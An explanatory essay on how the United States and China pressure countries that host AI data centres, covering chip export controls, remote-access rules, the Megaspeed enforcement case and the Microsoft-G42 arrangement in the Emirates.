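# Great-power pressure on countries that host rival AI computing and infrastructure

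## What hosting means and why outside powers try to influence it

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) train and run their systems on specialised chips, which companies install by the thousand in data centres, buildings with heavy power supplies, cooling and fast network links. Nvidia, an American company, designs the chips that most leading developers want. Since October 2022 the US government has restricted their sale to China. Chinese companies have looked for computing power in other countries instead, and Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, makes AI chips that those countries could buy. A *host state* is a third country with foreign-owned, foreign-supplied or foreign-used AI infrastructure on its territory. The American and Chinese governments both try to influence what infrastructure host states accept and whom it serves.

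A host country mostly supplies land, electricity, a connection to the international cable network, and a legal system in which the owner can register a company and enforce contracts. According to *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis from CSIS, a Washington think tank, commercial operators tend to choose places with cheap power, few obstacles to building and generous financial incentives, and national security does not guide their choice.

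The host also lets the chips through customs, but advanced American chips may need an export licence from the US government as well. The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026), calls access to competitive chips a critical factor for any data centre outside the United States.

American and Chinese developers gain different things from using data centres abroad. An American company gets room to grow, since CSIS argues that demand for computing is rising too fast for US soil to hold all of it. A Chinese company may get the use of chips that it cannot lawfully buy, without sending anyone to the site. Engineers in Beijing can send code and data to a data centre abroad, train a model there, and download its *weights*, the file of numbers that training produces. This is *remote access*, which means using chips over a network, usually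 by renting them, without owning or importing them. *Offshore compute* is the wider term for all the computing power that a developer uses in data centres outside its home country.

### Four arrangements that look alike

A Chinese connection to a foreign data centre can mean at least four different things, which raise different concerns. News reports tend to group them together.

In the simplest case a Chinese developer rents time on American chips in a building that somebody else owns. The worry is that the host is helping a rival's developers. The quantities can be large. CSIS, using figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis, expected ByteDance, the parent company of TikTok, to lease 628 megawatts of data-centre capacity in Malaysia by 2027, nearly a fifth of the capacity that it projected for the whole country. (That was a projection from the time of the AI Diffusion Rule of January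 2025, and the American rules have changed twice since.)

A Chinese company can also own the data centre, through a subsidiary registered in the host state. The computing may again serve a rival's developers, but the company now holds the hardware too, and could move it. Moving controlled chips to a user or country not authorised to receive them is called *diversion*. Ownership is hard to establish. Fulcrum's *The US-China AI Chip War*, a commentary on South-East Asia, describes layers of holding companies in places such as the Cayman Islands and the British Virgin Islands, which local regulators often cannot see through. Owning can also be hard to distinguish from renting. DayOne, an operator that grew out of the Chinese data-centre company GDS, leases much of its new Malaysian capacity to ByteDance, according to CSIS.

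A host government may instead buy Chinese chips, such as Huawei's Ascend line, the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's. The sale gives Chinese developers no computing and, if anything, leaves fewer chips for Chinese laboratories. American officials worry about the spread of a rival's equipment, because engineers learn Huawei's software, later orders follow the first, and threats to withhold American chips become less effective. The obvious remedies conflict, because keeping American chips away from Chinese tenants means selling fewer of them to hosts or attaching more conditions, while keeping hosts from buying Ascend means selling them American chips more freely.

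In the fourth arrangement, a foreign company runs a host's cloud service (computing and storage that customers rent over the internet) or the undersea cable that carries its traffic. The operator may be able to copy or interrupt the data passing through, and its home government may be able to order it to. This risk depends little on whose chips the operator uses, and a host can worry about American operators as well as Chinese ones.

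Import figures count the AI chips that arrive in a country, whether or not they stay there. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) points out that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand came to rank regularly among the ten largest importers of AI chips as US controls on China tightened. It reasonably links the rise to data centres built to serve Chinese customers, though it allows that some of the chips probably went on to China. Fulcrum reports that in May 2026 US authorities publicly flagged a Bangkok firm for allegedly helping to divert billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia-powered servers to Chinese companies. If the allegation is right, those servers passed through Thailand without being hosted there.

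### Persuasion, inducement and coercion

An outside government can use persuasion, inducement or coercion to influence a host. *Persuasion* means using argument or information to change the host's view of its own interests, with no reward or penalty attached. A briefing on what a foreign cloud operator could do with the host's data is an example. *Inducement* means offering a benefit, such as finance or a quicker chip licence, on condition that the host acts as asked. *Coercion* means threatening to harm the host unless it acts as asked, and the threatened harm can range from a tariff to, at the extreme, an attack.

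Inducement and coercion are harder to tell apart than their definitions suggest, because the difference depends on what the host was used to. CSIS notes that buyers in parts of the Middle East and Central Asia had needed a licence for every controlled chip, and that the AI Diffusion Rule would have let them buy up to a limit without one. That would have been a concession to them, but the same limit would have penalised countries that had previously bought freely.

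Threats can be meant to deter or to compel. *Deterrence* means discouraging an action that the other side has not yet taken, either by making the action unlikely to succeed (deterrence by *denial*) or by threatening retaliation (deterrence by *punishment*). In *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling distinguished deterrence from *compellence*, which means making somebody do something, including stopping or undoing what they already do. A deterrent threat can stand for years, and the target complies by not acting, which lets it claim that it never meant to act. A compellent threat needs a deadline, and everyone can see the target give way.

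Whether an outside power is deterring or compelling a host depends largely on timing. Warning a government against a Huawei contract before it signs is deterrence, while making it remove the equipment two years later is compellence. Compellence is likely to be harder, because by then the government has spent the money and would have to back down in public.

### Why pressure on a host is indirect

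Pressure on hosts differs from textbook coercion, in which the party being threatened is also the one whose behaviour is supposed to change. Suppose the US government wants to slow a Chinese developer and tells a host that future chip supplies depend on turning that developer away. For the host, this is compellence by threat of punishment, because it must evict a paying tenant or lose the chips. For the developer, it is denial, because it has received no threat but has less computing available abroad.

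Several things must happen before a threat produces the intended result. The host has to give in, then identify its Chinese tenants and remove them. According to Fulcrum, many South-East Asian governments lack the institutional capacity for this more than they lack the will. Even if the host succeeds, the developer may turn to displacement. *Displacement* is the movement of a developer's work to another host, to its home country or to other chips after one route is closed. If displacement is easy, the host is worse off and the developer carries on much as before, so the pressure may fail even when the host complies fully.

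An outside power can bypass the host government by imposing legal obligations on the companies that sell and hold the chips. The US government relies heavily on this approach, which an unusual feature of its export law makes possible.

### How American law follows a chip abroad

American export controls continue to apply to an item after it leaves the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department body that writes and enforces the controls, regulates the first shipment out of the country, *re-exports* from one foreign country to another, and *transfers in-country*, which are changes of user or use within a single foreign country. An operator in Jakarta may therefore need American permission to sell a server to a buyer in the same city.

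US jurisdiction can extend to chips made abroad. Nvidia designs its chips in California, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes most of them. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* explains that under the *foreign direct product rules*, US jurisdiction covers an article made entirely abroad, with no American parts, if it is the direct product of American technology, software or equipment. Morgan Lewis counts more than a dozen such rules, each for particular items, countries or companies. Advanced chips are hard to make without American tools or design software, so these rules apply broadly.

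Another provision, General Prohibition 10, also covers people who export nothing. It forbids anyone to buy, finance, store, service or use a controlled item if they know that a violation has occurred or is about to occur, and "knowledge" includes awareness that a violation is highly probable. In May 2025 BIS applied this rule to certain Chinese chips, including Huawei's Ascend. It judged that designing and producing them had very probably required an American licence, and warned that using them without authorisation could bring penalties up to imprisonment. BIS therefore claims jurisdiction over a host that buys Ascend chips from China for its own data centre, even if no American party is involved in the deal.

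Renting computing capacity fits less easily under export controls, because the chips stay in the data centre. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier BIS advice that providing computing capacity fell outside the regulations because the provider ships nothing to the user. The *November 2026 rule*, the BIS interim final rule that covers remote access and adds licence requirements for named countries, controls renting based on how the data centre uses its chips. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that chips already in place abroad can now need new authorisation if that use changes. The extent of BIS's statutory authority over renting is open to dispute, and WilmerHale points out that BIS had backed a bill in Congress on remote access, apparently because it thought it needed new legislation.

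American inspectors need the host's consent to enter a foreign data centre. The law has force abroad mainly because companies want to keep buying American technology. A violator can lose its export privileges or be put on the *Entity List*, the US list of foreign organisations to which controlled goods may not be sent without a licence. An operator that wants next year's Nvidia chips therefore has a much stronger reason to obey than one that has already chosen Chinese equipment and has no American business to lose.

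### Chronology and the three country tiers

- 7 October 2022: BIS releases its controls on exports of advanced computing chips to China, a date that the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) records.
- 17 October 2023: the Bureau of Industry and Security releases a revision, which extends the controls to chips that go to third countries for companies with headquarters in China or Macau.
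- 15 January 2025: BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule.
- 13 May 2025: BIS announces that it will rescind that rule and tells its officials not to enforce it, two days before companies had to comply.
- 19 November 2026: BIS publishes the replacement, which takes effect the same day and, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advancing national security through technology leadership and vigilant export controls*, formalises the rescission.

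The AI Diffusion Rule was the only attempt to specify every country's access to advanced chips, although BIS never enforced its main requirements. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) describes the rule's three tiers. The first included the United States and 18 partners that could import advanced chips without a licence: Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. The third included China, Russia and other countries under a US arms embargo, for which BIS would refuse licence applications by default.

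Nearly all other countries fell into the second tier, which had a cap measured in *total processing performance* (TPP). TPP is the US regulatory measure of a chip's computing power, roughly its operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation. CSIS converts the basic allowance to about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips per country through the end of 2027. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s did not count against the cap, and a second-tier company that met strict security conditions could accumulate up to roughly 320,000. The basic allowance is equivalent to about 22,000 of the newer B200 chips. Because the allowance is a fixed amount of computing power, a country limited to it falls further behind the leaders each year as their machines improve.

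American cloud companies with a worldwide authorisation had to keep at least half of their AI computing in the United States and at least three quarters in first-tier countries, with no more than 7 per cent in any one second-tier country. This cap limited how much such a company could build in a second-tier country, even if that country met every requirement.

The AI Diffusion Rule put Poland and the Baltic states, all NATO members, in the second tier with India, Israel, Singapore, Switzerland and Yemen, so the tiers did not follow alliances. CSIS infers an unwritten test of whether a government could and would police re-exports as strictly as the United States does. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) lists harm to relations with dozens of second-tier countries as one reason for dropping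 the rule.

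## The case for denying rivals computing power abroad

AI developers can use chips without owning them. Many American officials, legislators and analysts therefore argue that restricting shipments of advanced chips to China achieves little while a Chinese company can rent the same chips in Malaysia. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, used this argument to support a bill on remote access. He claimed that American chips in data centres outside China were fuelling the Chinese Communist Party's AI ambitions, and that export law should cover cloud computing as it covers physical chips, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026).

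The argument is hard to fault within its limits, since a developer can train a model abroad and bring the weights home. A Chinese company that rents computing power abroad mainly gives up security of supply, because the data center's owner can cut off its access and a foreign government can change the law. If Washington never exploits that weakness, its controls make Chinese AI work more expensive and less convenient but do little to limit how much of it gets done.

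ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, estimates in *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* that rented foreign chips supply roughly a fifth of China's AI computing. It measures the gain from cutting off access to them by how much later Chinese firms would reach a given level of computing. In its model, each tenth of that rented computing that Washington cuts off sets China's frontier computing back by slightly more than a month by the end of 2028. At that rate, a six-month delay would require cutting off somewhat under 60 per cent. ChinaTalk calls its numbers illustrative and concedes that the gap between Chinese and American models would be narrower than the gap in computing, since a laboratory can train on a rival's outputs or steal its weights. But a company with a copied model still needs chips to run it for customers, so losing the rented chips would also hurt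 its ability to serve them.

### The data-centre control

BIS released a rule to this end in mid-November 2026. BIS, which has to enforce the rule, announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it and directed its release (BIS, 2026). WilmerHale takes this unusual wording as evidence that the government was split over whether to issue the rule.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) both confirm that the interim rule on remote access to GPUs starts on 19 November. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms' remote access* said it would start in 90 days, apparently confusing the start date with the deadline for data centres that already had Chinese customers. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and could still amend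 the rule.

The core of the rule is section 744.24, a new part of the export regulations. It is an *end-use control*, so whether a licence is needed depends on what the buyer will do with the chips. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips, or servers containing them, needs a licence if they know the chips are going to a foreign data centre that provides, or will provide, covered companies with more than 12 million TPP of computing. A *covered company* is one with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or in one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. A Chinese company's subsidiary registered in Singapore is therefore covered. BIS will consider applications case by case.

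The control applies to computing provided "to or for" covered companies, and BIS reads "for" broadly. Holland & Knight explains that this includes a data centre whose non-Chinese customer, such as a Singaporean start-up, trains models for a Chinese company or supplies models to one.

### What 12 million TPP means in chips

BIS adds up the TPP of all the chips that covered companies can use. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. Dividing the threshold by that figure gives 12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96, which means that 757 H100s stay under the limit and 758 exceed it. The newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, and 12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 ≈ 333.3, so the 334th chip crosses the line. The National Law Review makes the same calculation for other hardware:

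| Hardware | Approximate TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12 million TPP |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B200s | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| Rack of 72 B300s | 3,888,000 | 4 |

These quantities are small for an industry that counts its chips in the hundreds of thousands. The AI Diffusion Rule exempted small orders that could be more than twice as large. Unlike that exemption, which applied to orders, the new threshold counts the computing that covered companies can use, regardless of who bought the chips or in how many shipments. Oracle's reported lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent would have been about 130 times the threshold even if each chip were no better than an H100. According to ChinaTalk, Oracle cancelled the lease in early November after American officials expressed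 concern.

BIS counts *linked data centres* together, so an operator cannot stay under the limit by spreading its servers over several buildings that work as one. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centres as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole, and a digital link is enough. Unlinked sites appear to count separately. If so, a Chinese developer could rent 700 H100s in each of ten unconnected buildings without taking any of them over the limit. It could use the chips to answer customers' queries, because that work is easy to divide between sites. Training a large model is much harder to divide because the chips must exchange data constantly, and connecting the buildings to allow this would make them linked.

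### Checking the tenants

A company that sells servers may have little idea who rents them, but BIS requires it to obtain the data centre's records of its customer checks and be able to hand them over. The checks must establish whether anyone based in a covered country owns or controls a customer, directly or indirectly. If the data centre will not or cannot answer, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. This presumption can block the sale of chips to a data centre if one of its customers is owned through layers of Cayman Islands holding companies, which used to protect such customers from scrutiny.

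The duty continues after delivery, and an operator needs a new licence if it later begins renting to Chinese customers above the threshold. WilmerHale points out that this applies even to an operator that had no part in importing the chips, and that American-run data centres are not exempt. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes restrictions on remote access as a move from blocking individual shipments to managing how computing accumulates and how people use it over time. This is harder than counting crates at customs, because finding out who logs in to a server requires the operator's records and a way to verify them.

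Data centres already serving covered companies have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after the effective date, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". In Schelling's terms, this is compellence with a deadline, although BIS addresses it to companies rather than the host government. The drafting is poor. WilmerHale notes that BIS does not identify which prohibition the licence would lift or define the "significant" computing that triggers the duty, though BIS seems to mean the same 12 million TPP.

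BIS also claims that some of this renting was illegal all along. Since 2023 its rules have required a licence for chips exported "for an entity" with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China. According to Holland & Knight, BIS now maintains that the phrase has always covered chips for a data centre where such a company remotely uses more than half of the total computing, and advises violators to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past deployments contestable, and the National Law Review mocks them at length.

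The older test is based on a share of the data centre and the newer one on an amount, so they cover different facilities. A data centre with 100,000 H100s that rents 40 per cent of them to ByteDance passes the older test but exceeds the new threshold by a factor of more than 50. Another with 500 H100s, all rented to ByteDance, fails the older test but is under the new threshold. Earlier in November, Nvidia told data-centre operators that 51 per cent of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, Tom's Hardware reported. Nvidia may have had the older test in mind, and an operator that relied on its advice could still need a licence under the new rule.

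### The exemption for recommender systems

The data-centre control does not apply when covered companies use the computing only for a *commercial recommender system* and the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS. The definition covers tools designed and used exclusively to rank, filter or suggest products, services or content, and excludes any system that generates new content. The software that picks the next video in a feed probably qualifies, but a chatbot does not.

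ByteDance is the obvious beneficiary. Of the data centres in the Malaysian state of Johor that probably have Chinese tenants, DayOne runs the two largest. It earns 69 per cent of its revenue from a single short-video company, which ChinaTalk takes to be ByteDance. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, warned that a broad reading could create "a loophole you can drive a Mack truck through". His worry seems justified, because the same chip can rank videos by day and train a language model at night. The word "exclusively" lets BIS punish the training, but BIS has to discover it first, and the exporter's report will contain only what the tenant has declared.

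### Licences for five countries, and possibly a sixth

Another part of the rule, in section 742.6, requires a licence for advanced chips sent to or moved within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a heightened risk of diversion. The requirement applies whatever the intended use, so a Brazilian bank that wants the chips for its own fraud detection needs a licence.

Recipients that are headquartered in the United States or have an ultimate parent there are exempt if the supplier sends BIS a monthly report on the parties, products and quantities. Google can therefore equip a data centre in Johor without waiting for a licence, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply. Suppliers to Google's data centre would still need a licence if they knew that it rented more than 12 million TPP to Alibaba, because the exemption does not cover renting.

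Holland & Knight also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for transactions that involve only preapproved entities, while Morrison Foerster and WilmerHale name just the five. The accounts may be compatible, because Morrison Foerster also reports that the rule restores earlier licence requirements for three groups of countries, one of which includes the Emirates. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* observed in 2025 that the controls in force before the AI Diffusion Rule already covered most of the Middle East. If this reading is right, exporters would have needed a licence for the Emirates anyway, and the change is the exception, which is a concession.

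When BIS reviews a company's order from one of the five named countries, it will also consider the conduct of that country's government. According to another article in the National Law Review (2026), BIS will weigh the effectiveness of the country's own export controls and its cooperation with BIS on enforcement, alongside American security and foreign policy. A Thai operator with blameless customers could lose a licence because Thai customs officers rarely inspect exported servers. BIS can also add countries to the list, which gives the governments of unlisted countries a reason to police their data centres.

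The Commerce Department has reserved a harsher measure for governments that do not. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that the department will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and could respond with import restrictions and Entity List designations. "Could" commits it to nothing. Still, restrictions on imports would fall on companies with no connection to AI, such as clothing or furniture exporters, and would give a host's trade ministry a stake in who rents its servers. (Malaysia's trade minister had said only days before the rule came out that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use.)

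This brings the rule close to coercing governments rather than regulating an American product. A licence for an Nvidia chip sets a condition on something the United States could decline to sell, but restricting a country's other exports would penalise unrelated trade and give a government that considered it unfair more reason to retaliate.

### Chinese subsidiaries and Chinese chips

Some Chinese companies have bought chips abroad through subsidiaries instead of renting them. The 2023 controls required a licence for sales to these subsidiaries. The AI Diffusion Rule moved the requirement for the most advanced chips into its worldwide licensing system, and when BIS stopped enforcing that system in May 2025, exporters began to ask whether the requirement had lapsed as well. On 31 May 2026, BIS confirmed in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*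 that the requirement still applied to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the company was located.

The number of chips that went through the gap is uncertain. One unnamed source in the chip supply chain told Reuters that it was in the hundreds of thousands (Quartz, 2026). Nvidia told Reuters that the guidance did not affect it, because the Commerce Department had already sent it the requirement by letter. The guidance let bona fide data-centre operators keep using the chips they had "until further notice", which matters to anyone whom BIS now accuses of having broken the law since 2023.

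ChinaTalk, citing a House of Representatives disclosure, reports that ByteDance and Alibaba applied for licences covering 1.12 million H200s for their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and that BIS returned every application without action.

A host that loses access to Nvidia's chips may turn to Huawei's Ascend chips, although BIS warned in May 2025 that anyone considering them should first confirm with the supplier that the necessary American authorisations were in effect. A Malaysian ministry, for example, could hardly do this, because it would have to ask Huawei for evidence of a licence that BIS has very probably never granted. Ascend sales abroad give Chinese developers no extra computing, so supporters of denial have to defend the warning as a way of keeping hosts dependent on American chips.

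Mondaq describes a second warning, which BIS issued the same day and which anticipated the November 2026 rule. BIS advised that supplying advanced chips to a data centre that trained models for Chinese companies was a red flag for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence uses. A foreign company that trained such models could be added to the Entity List if the models could support those uses. Eighteen months later BIS dropped the military link in the new rule, so a Chinese company's identity and the amount of computing are enough to trigger it.

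### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company that reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips, has become the leading example of how an intermediary might get around the export controls. The Commerce Department began investigating possible export violations in 2024. Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026), drawing on a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice Departments, reports that investigators asked Nvidia in May 2025 for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, BIS agents and Singaporean law enforcement officials inspected the company together, and Nvidia stopped selling to it. The Justice Department then took over the criminal part of the investigation.

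On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on the Entity List, citing a significant risk that they would take part in diversion. One of the six is a Singapore unit of Alibaba, according to Eastland and Diaz in *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe*. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, Alibaba denies ever diverting restricted chips, and the joint statement announced no charges. The Chinese foreign ministry accused Washington of abusing export controls and promised "necessary measures", according to UA.News' *US confirms investigation into Singapore cloud company Megaspeed*.

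If the allegations are true, they support the argument for checking more than a buyer's name, because a Singaporean registration would have revealed little about where billions of dollars' worth of chips ended up. But enforcement was slow. The listing came seventeen months after Nvidia decided to stop selling, even though the host government had helped with the inspection. The Commerce Department had added nobody to the list since October 2025, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). In a letter quoted in MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*, Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, accused the department of leaving the offshore route open despite repeated warnings. Republicans also complained about the delay, and Senator Pete Ricketts proposed a bill that would have forced a decision within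 30 days.

McGuire doubts that the listing changes much. Commerce left out a footnote that would have extended it to foreign-made goods based on American technology, and most Nvidia chips are made in Taiwan. In Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*, a BIS spokesman disagrees, saying that exporting any advanced AI chip to Megaspeed is now unlawful, wherever it was made. BIS is probably right about the most advanced chips. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* explains that a separate foreign direct product rule already covers those chips worldwide, so the omission mainly affects weaker ones. For advanced chips, the listing replaces case-by-case review with a presumption that BIS will refuse a license.

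### Whether BIS has the authority

Supporters of denial have supplied one of the best arguments against the rule's legality. In 2009 BIS advised that a company providing computing capacity was not the exporter of what its customers produced with it, and in 2014 it advised that letting users run software in the cloud without downloading it was not an export of the software. To close what they saw as a gap, members of Congress drafted the Remote Access Security Act, which would add remote access to what BIS may control. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026. Senator Dave McCormick, a sponsor of the Senate version, justified the bill by saying that BIS "has no authority to require a license" when someone trains a model remotely on American chips. The bill had not become law when BIS issued its rule, and an operator challenging the rule in court could quote him.

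BIS can reply that, as Latham & Watkins notes, its old opinions were specific to their facts and never meant as a complete set of rules. More importantly, the new control applies to the hardware, and renting matters only as the end use that makes a licence necessary. This is fairly conventional for a new shipment to a data centre with known Chinese tenants, since export controls have long depended on what a buyer intends to do. The reasoning is more strained for chips already in place. BIS calls it a transfer when an operator in Johor replaces a Japanese customer with a Chinese one, even though the chips don't move and the operator keeps possession of them.

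Operators that want more Nvidia chips will probably comply without waiting for a court ruling. Legal doubt matters more to a host government, which can cite it when Washington asks it to help remove a tenant.

Other objections concern the drafting. BIS never defines "remote access". The rule also tightens checks on factories that make chips for outside designers. Holland & Knight warns that Israeli designers without prior approval face immediate disruption, because Israel is outside the groups of countries whose designers can qualify for authorisation. The Financial Times, cited by ChinaTalk, reports that TSMC and Samsung have begun to pause shipments to ByteDance, Baidu and phone makers such as Xiaomi. ChinaTalk supports the rule and expects BIS to fix the minor problems within weeks, but is less sure that the Commerce Department will enforce it.

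### Renting inside the United States

The rule's most awkward gap concerns chips inside the United States. The rule restricts exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country. Chips in a Virginia data centre have undergone none of these, and the National Law Review concludes that the rule does not cover them. A Chinese developer that loses its servers in Johor might therefore rent the same chips in the United States, and ChinaTalk expects BIS to address this in a clarification.

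Stopping Chinese developers from renting chips in American data centres may be harder than it sounds. The Bureau of Industry and Security has based its authority over renting on the export or transfer of a chip, and renting out a chip in Virginia involves no export. The Remote Access Security Act would fill the gap, because it defines remote access as a foreign person's use of any item under American jurisdiction from another location, including a server on American soil. One can defend domestic renting on the ground that American authorities can inspect a Virginia data centre without asking another government and can shut off a tenant at once. But this defence is inconsistent with the original argument that the location of the chips makes no difference to what a Chinese developer can do with them.

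The United States has also begun to allow some advanced chips into China itself. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register sets conditions for licences, including that shipments of each product to China and Macau may not exceed half the volume shipped to US customers, and that recipients must screen remote users. The Institute for Security and Technology judges that selling H200s to China eases Chinese firms' shortage of computing in the short term but has no visible effect on China's drive to build its own chips. If Washington asked Malaysia to evict ByteDance, a Malaysian minister could fairly reply that Washington is willing to license chips to ByteDance's competitors in China.

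## The case for winning hosts with American chips and finance

A government that cannot get enough American chips still wants data centres, and Chinese companies are willing to build them. Many American officials, chip makers and analysts conclude that Washington should put less effort into restricting hosts and more into supplying them. The Trump administration adopted part of this thinking in July 2025, when it published *America's AI Action Plan* and ordered the Commerce Department to promote exports of complete American AI systems. (It kept the export controls as well, and the plan called for robust enforcement of them.)

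The Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, made the case in detail in 2025, while the administration was looking for a replacement for the AI Diffusion Rule. Much of its argument concerns the cost of switching. Ministries and companies that have built their applications on an American cloud service would have to pay for new infrastructure, new software and staff retraining to move to a Chinese one. The first supplier may keep the customer for years and sell it more products, and the revenue helps pay for research at home.

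The supplier also keeps some control over how its machines are used, because a company that runs a cloud service can limit or cut off a customer whenever it chooses. Carnegie expects the spread of American infrastructure to give Washington a better view of AI development abroad and a way to deny computing to adversaries. On this view, exports can serve the same purpose as the controls. If Microsoft runs the servers in Jakarta, it can turn away a Chinese laboratory, but Washington would have little influence over servers that Huawei supplied and ran.

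The American government has much less say over chips that a host buys outright. Nobody can easily recall an installed chip, so the government can only threaten to withhold spare parts, software updates and later generations of chips. Whether American companies run the computing or only sell it therefore matters a good deal to the argument.

Carnegie also wanted Washington to move quickly. In 2025 the United States was the only country able to export advanced AI chips in quantity, and Chinese factories could not meet demand even at home. Amazon, Microsoft and Google held 59 per cent of the world's capacity in hyperscale data centres, the very large ones that serve cloud customers. But hosts could already get cloud services and AI models from China, and by some estimates Chinese digital products were up to 30 to 40 per cent cheaper than foreign ones. DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, became the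 most downloaded mobile app in 140 markets within weeks of its release.

The chip shortage could count against Carnegie's argument, because if Huawei has few chips to sell abroad, hosts have no alternative to American ones and Washington need not offer them much. Carnegie answers that the shortage will probably end, and that countries which have already built on American systems will then find it expensive to leave.

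### What goes into an American offer

The administration makes such offers mainly through the American AI Exports Program. The Commerce Department launched the program in October 2025 under Executive Order 14320 of 23 July 2025, according to Baker Botts' *U.S. Launches American AI Exports Program*. Consortia of American companies assemble "full-stack" packages of chips, servers, data storage, AI models, cybersecurity and sector-specific applications. A government with few engineers of its own can then buy a working system without negotiating separately with a chip designer, a cloud company and a model developer.

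The U.S. Department of Commerce describes the packages as a "menu" that American officials will offer to buyers around the world. It also plans to accept consortia formed for a single deal, which would supply only the layers that deal requires. The department had received 78 applications for the standing packages when applications closed on 30 June 2026, according to its *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). That number measures sellers' interest and doesn't show how many governments want to buy.

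The programme's benefits go first to the sellers. Simpson Thacher's *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals for American AI Exports Program* (2026) lists faster review of export licences for the consortia the department selects, and notes that the programme excludes Chinese companies and technology. Pillsbury (2026), another law firm, adds priority in government advocacy and referrals for federal financing, though a referral does not guarantee a loan. The likely lenders include the Export-Import Bank, which finances foreign purchases of American goods, and the Development Finance Corporation, which invests in projects in poorer countries. Carnegie urged Washington to expand both and simplify their procedures.

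The governments of Abu Dhabi and Riyadh can pay for their own data centres, but they lack permission to import the chips. A licence is therefore the most valuable thing Washington can offer them, and it costs the Treasury nothing. They may not see it as a gift, however, since the American government imposed the licence requirement.

Carnegie proposes that Washington ask host countries for a few narrow commitments in return for its help. Hosts would align their export controls with American ones, meet security standards for data centres, and remove Chinese networking hardware from sensitive systems. American negotiators have asked Gulf governments for more, including that they exclude Chinese customers, and those governments have offered large investments in the United States.

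### The United Arab Emirates and G42

The United Arab Emirates is the most developed example of the approach. Its leading AI company, G42, has close ties to the government. G42 used Huawei equipment and owned shares in Chinese technology companies before turning to American suppliers. Chavez (2025) traces the change in *U.S. AI Statecraft*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

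In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 for a minority stake and a board seat. G42 agreed to run its AI services on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. They also signed an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. Despite its name, it is a contract between the companies, though both governments contributed to the negotiations. Neither company had published the text by October 2025. Public reports suggest that G42 must check its customers' identities and keep out Chinese entities, and that a joint committee should meet every quarter to review compliance. Microsoft can seek financial penalties through arbitration in London, outside the Emirati courts. Microsoft has also considered putting the chips and model weights in a "vault within a vault", which would separate them from the rest of the building physically and by software.

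G42 went further than the agreement required. It removed its Huawei equipment, gave up its stakes in Chinese companies and began screening business partners against the US government's consolidated list of restricted parties. Chavez classifies the removal and divestments as voluntary, though Washington's wishes plainly influenced them. If that is right, the United States gained more than it negotiated, but G42 might also be able to buy Huawei servers again, for a building that Microsoft does not run, without breaching the agreement.

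In September 2024 the US government approved exports of advanced chips to a facility that Microsoft operates in the Emirates. G42 provides the data centre, and Microsoft runs its own closed-off cloud inside it under the licence. The agreement and the licence appear to cover only this arrangement, not G42's projects with other suppliers.

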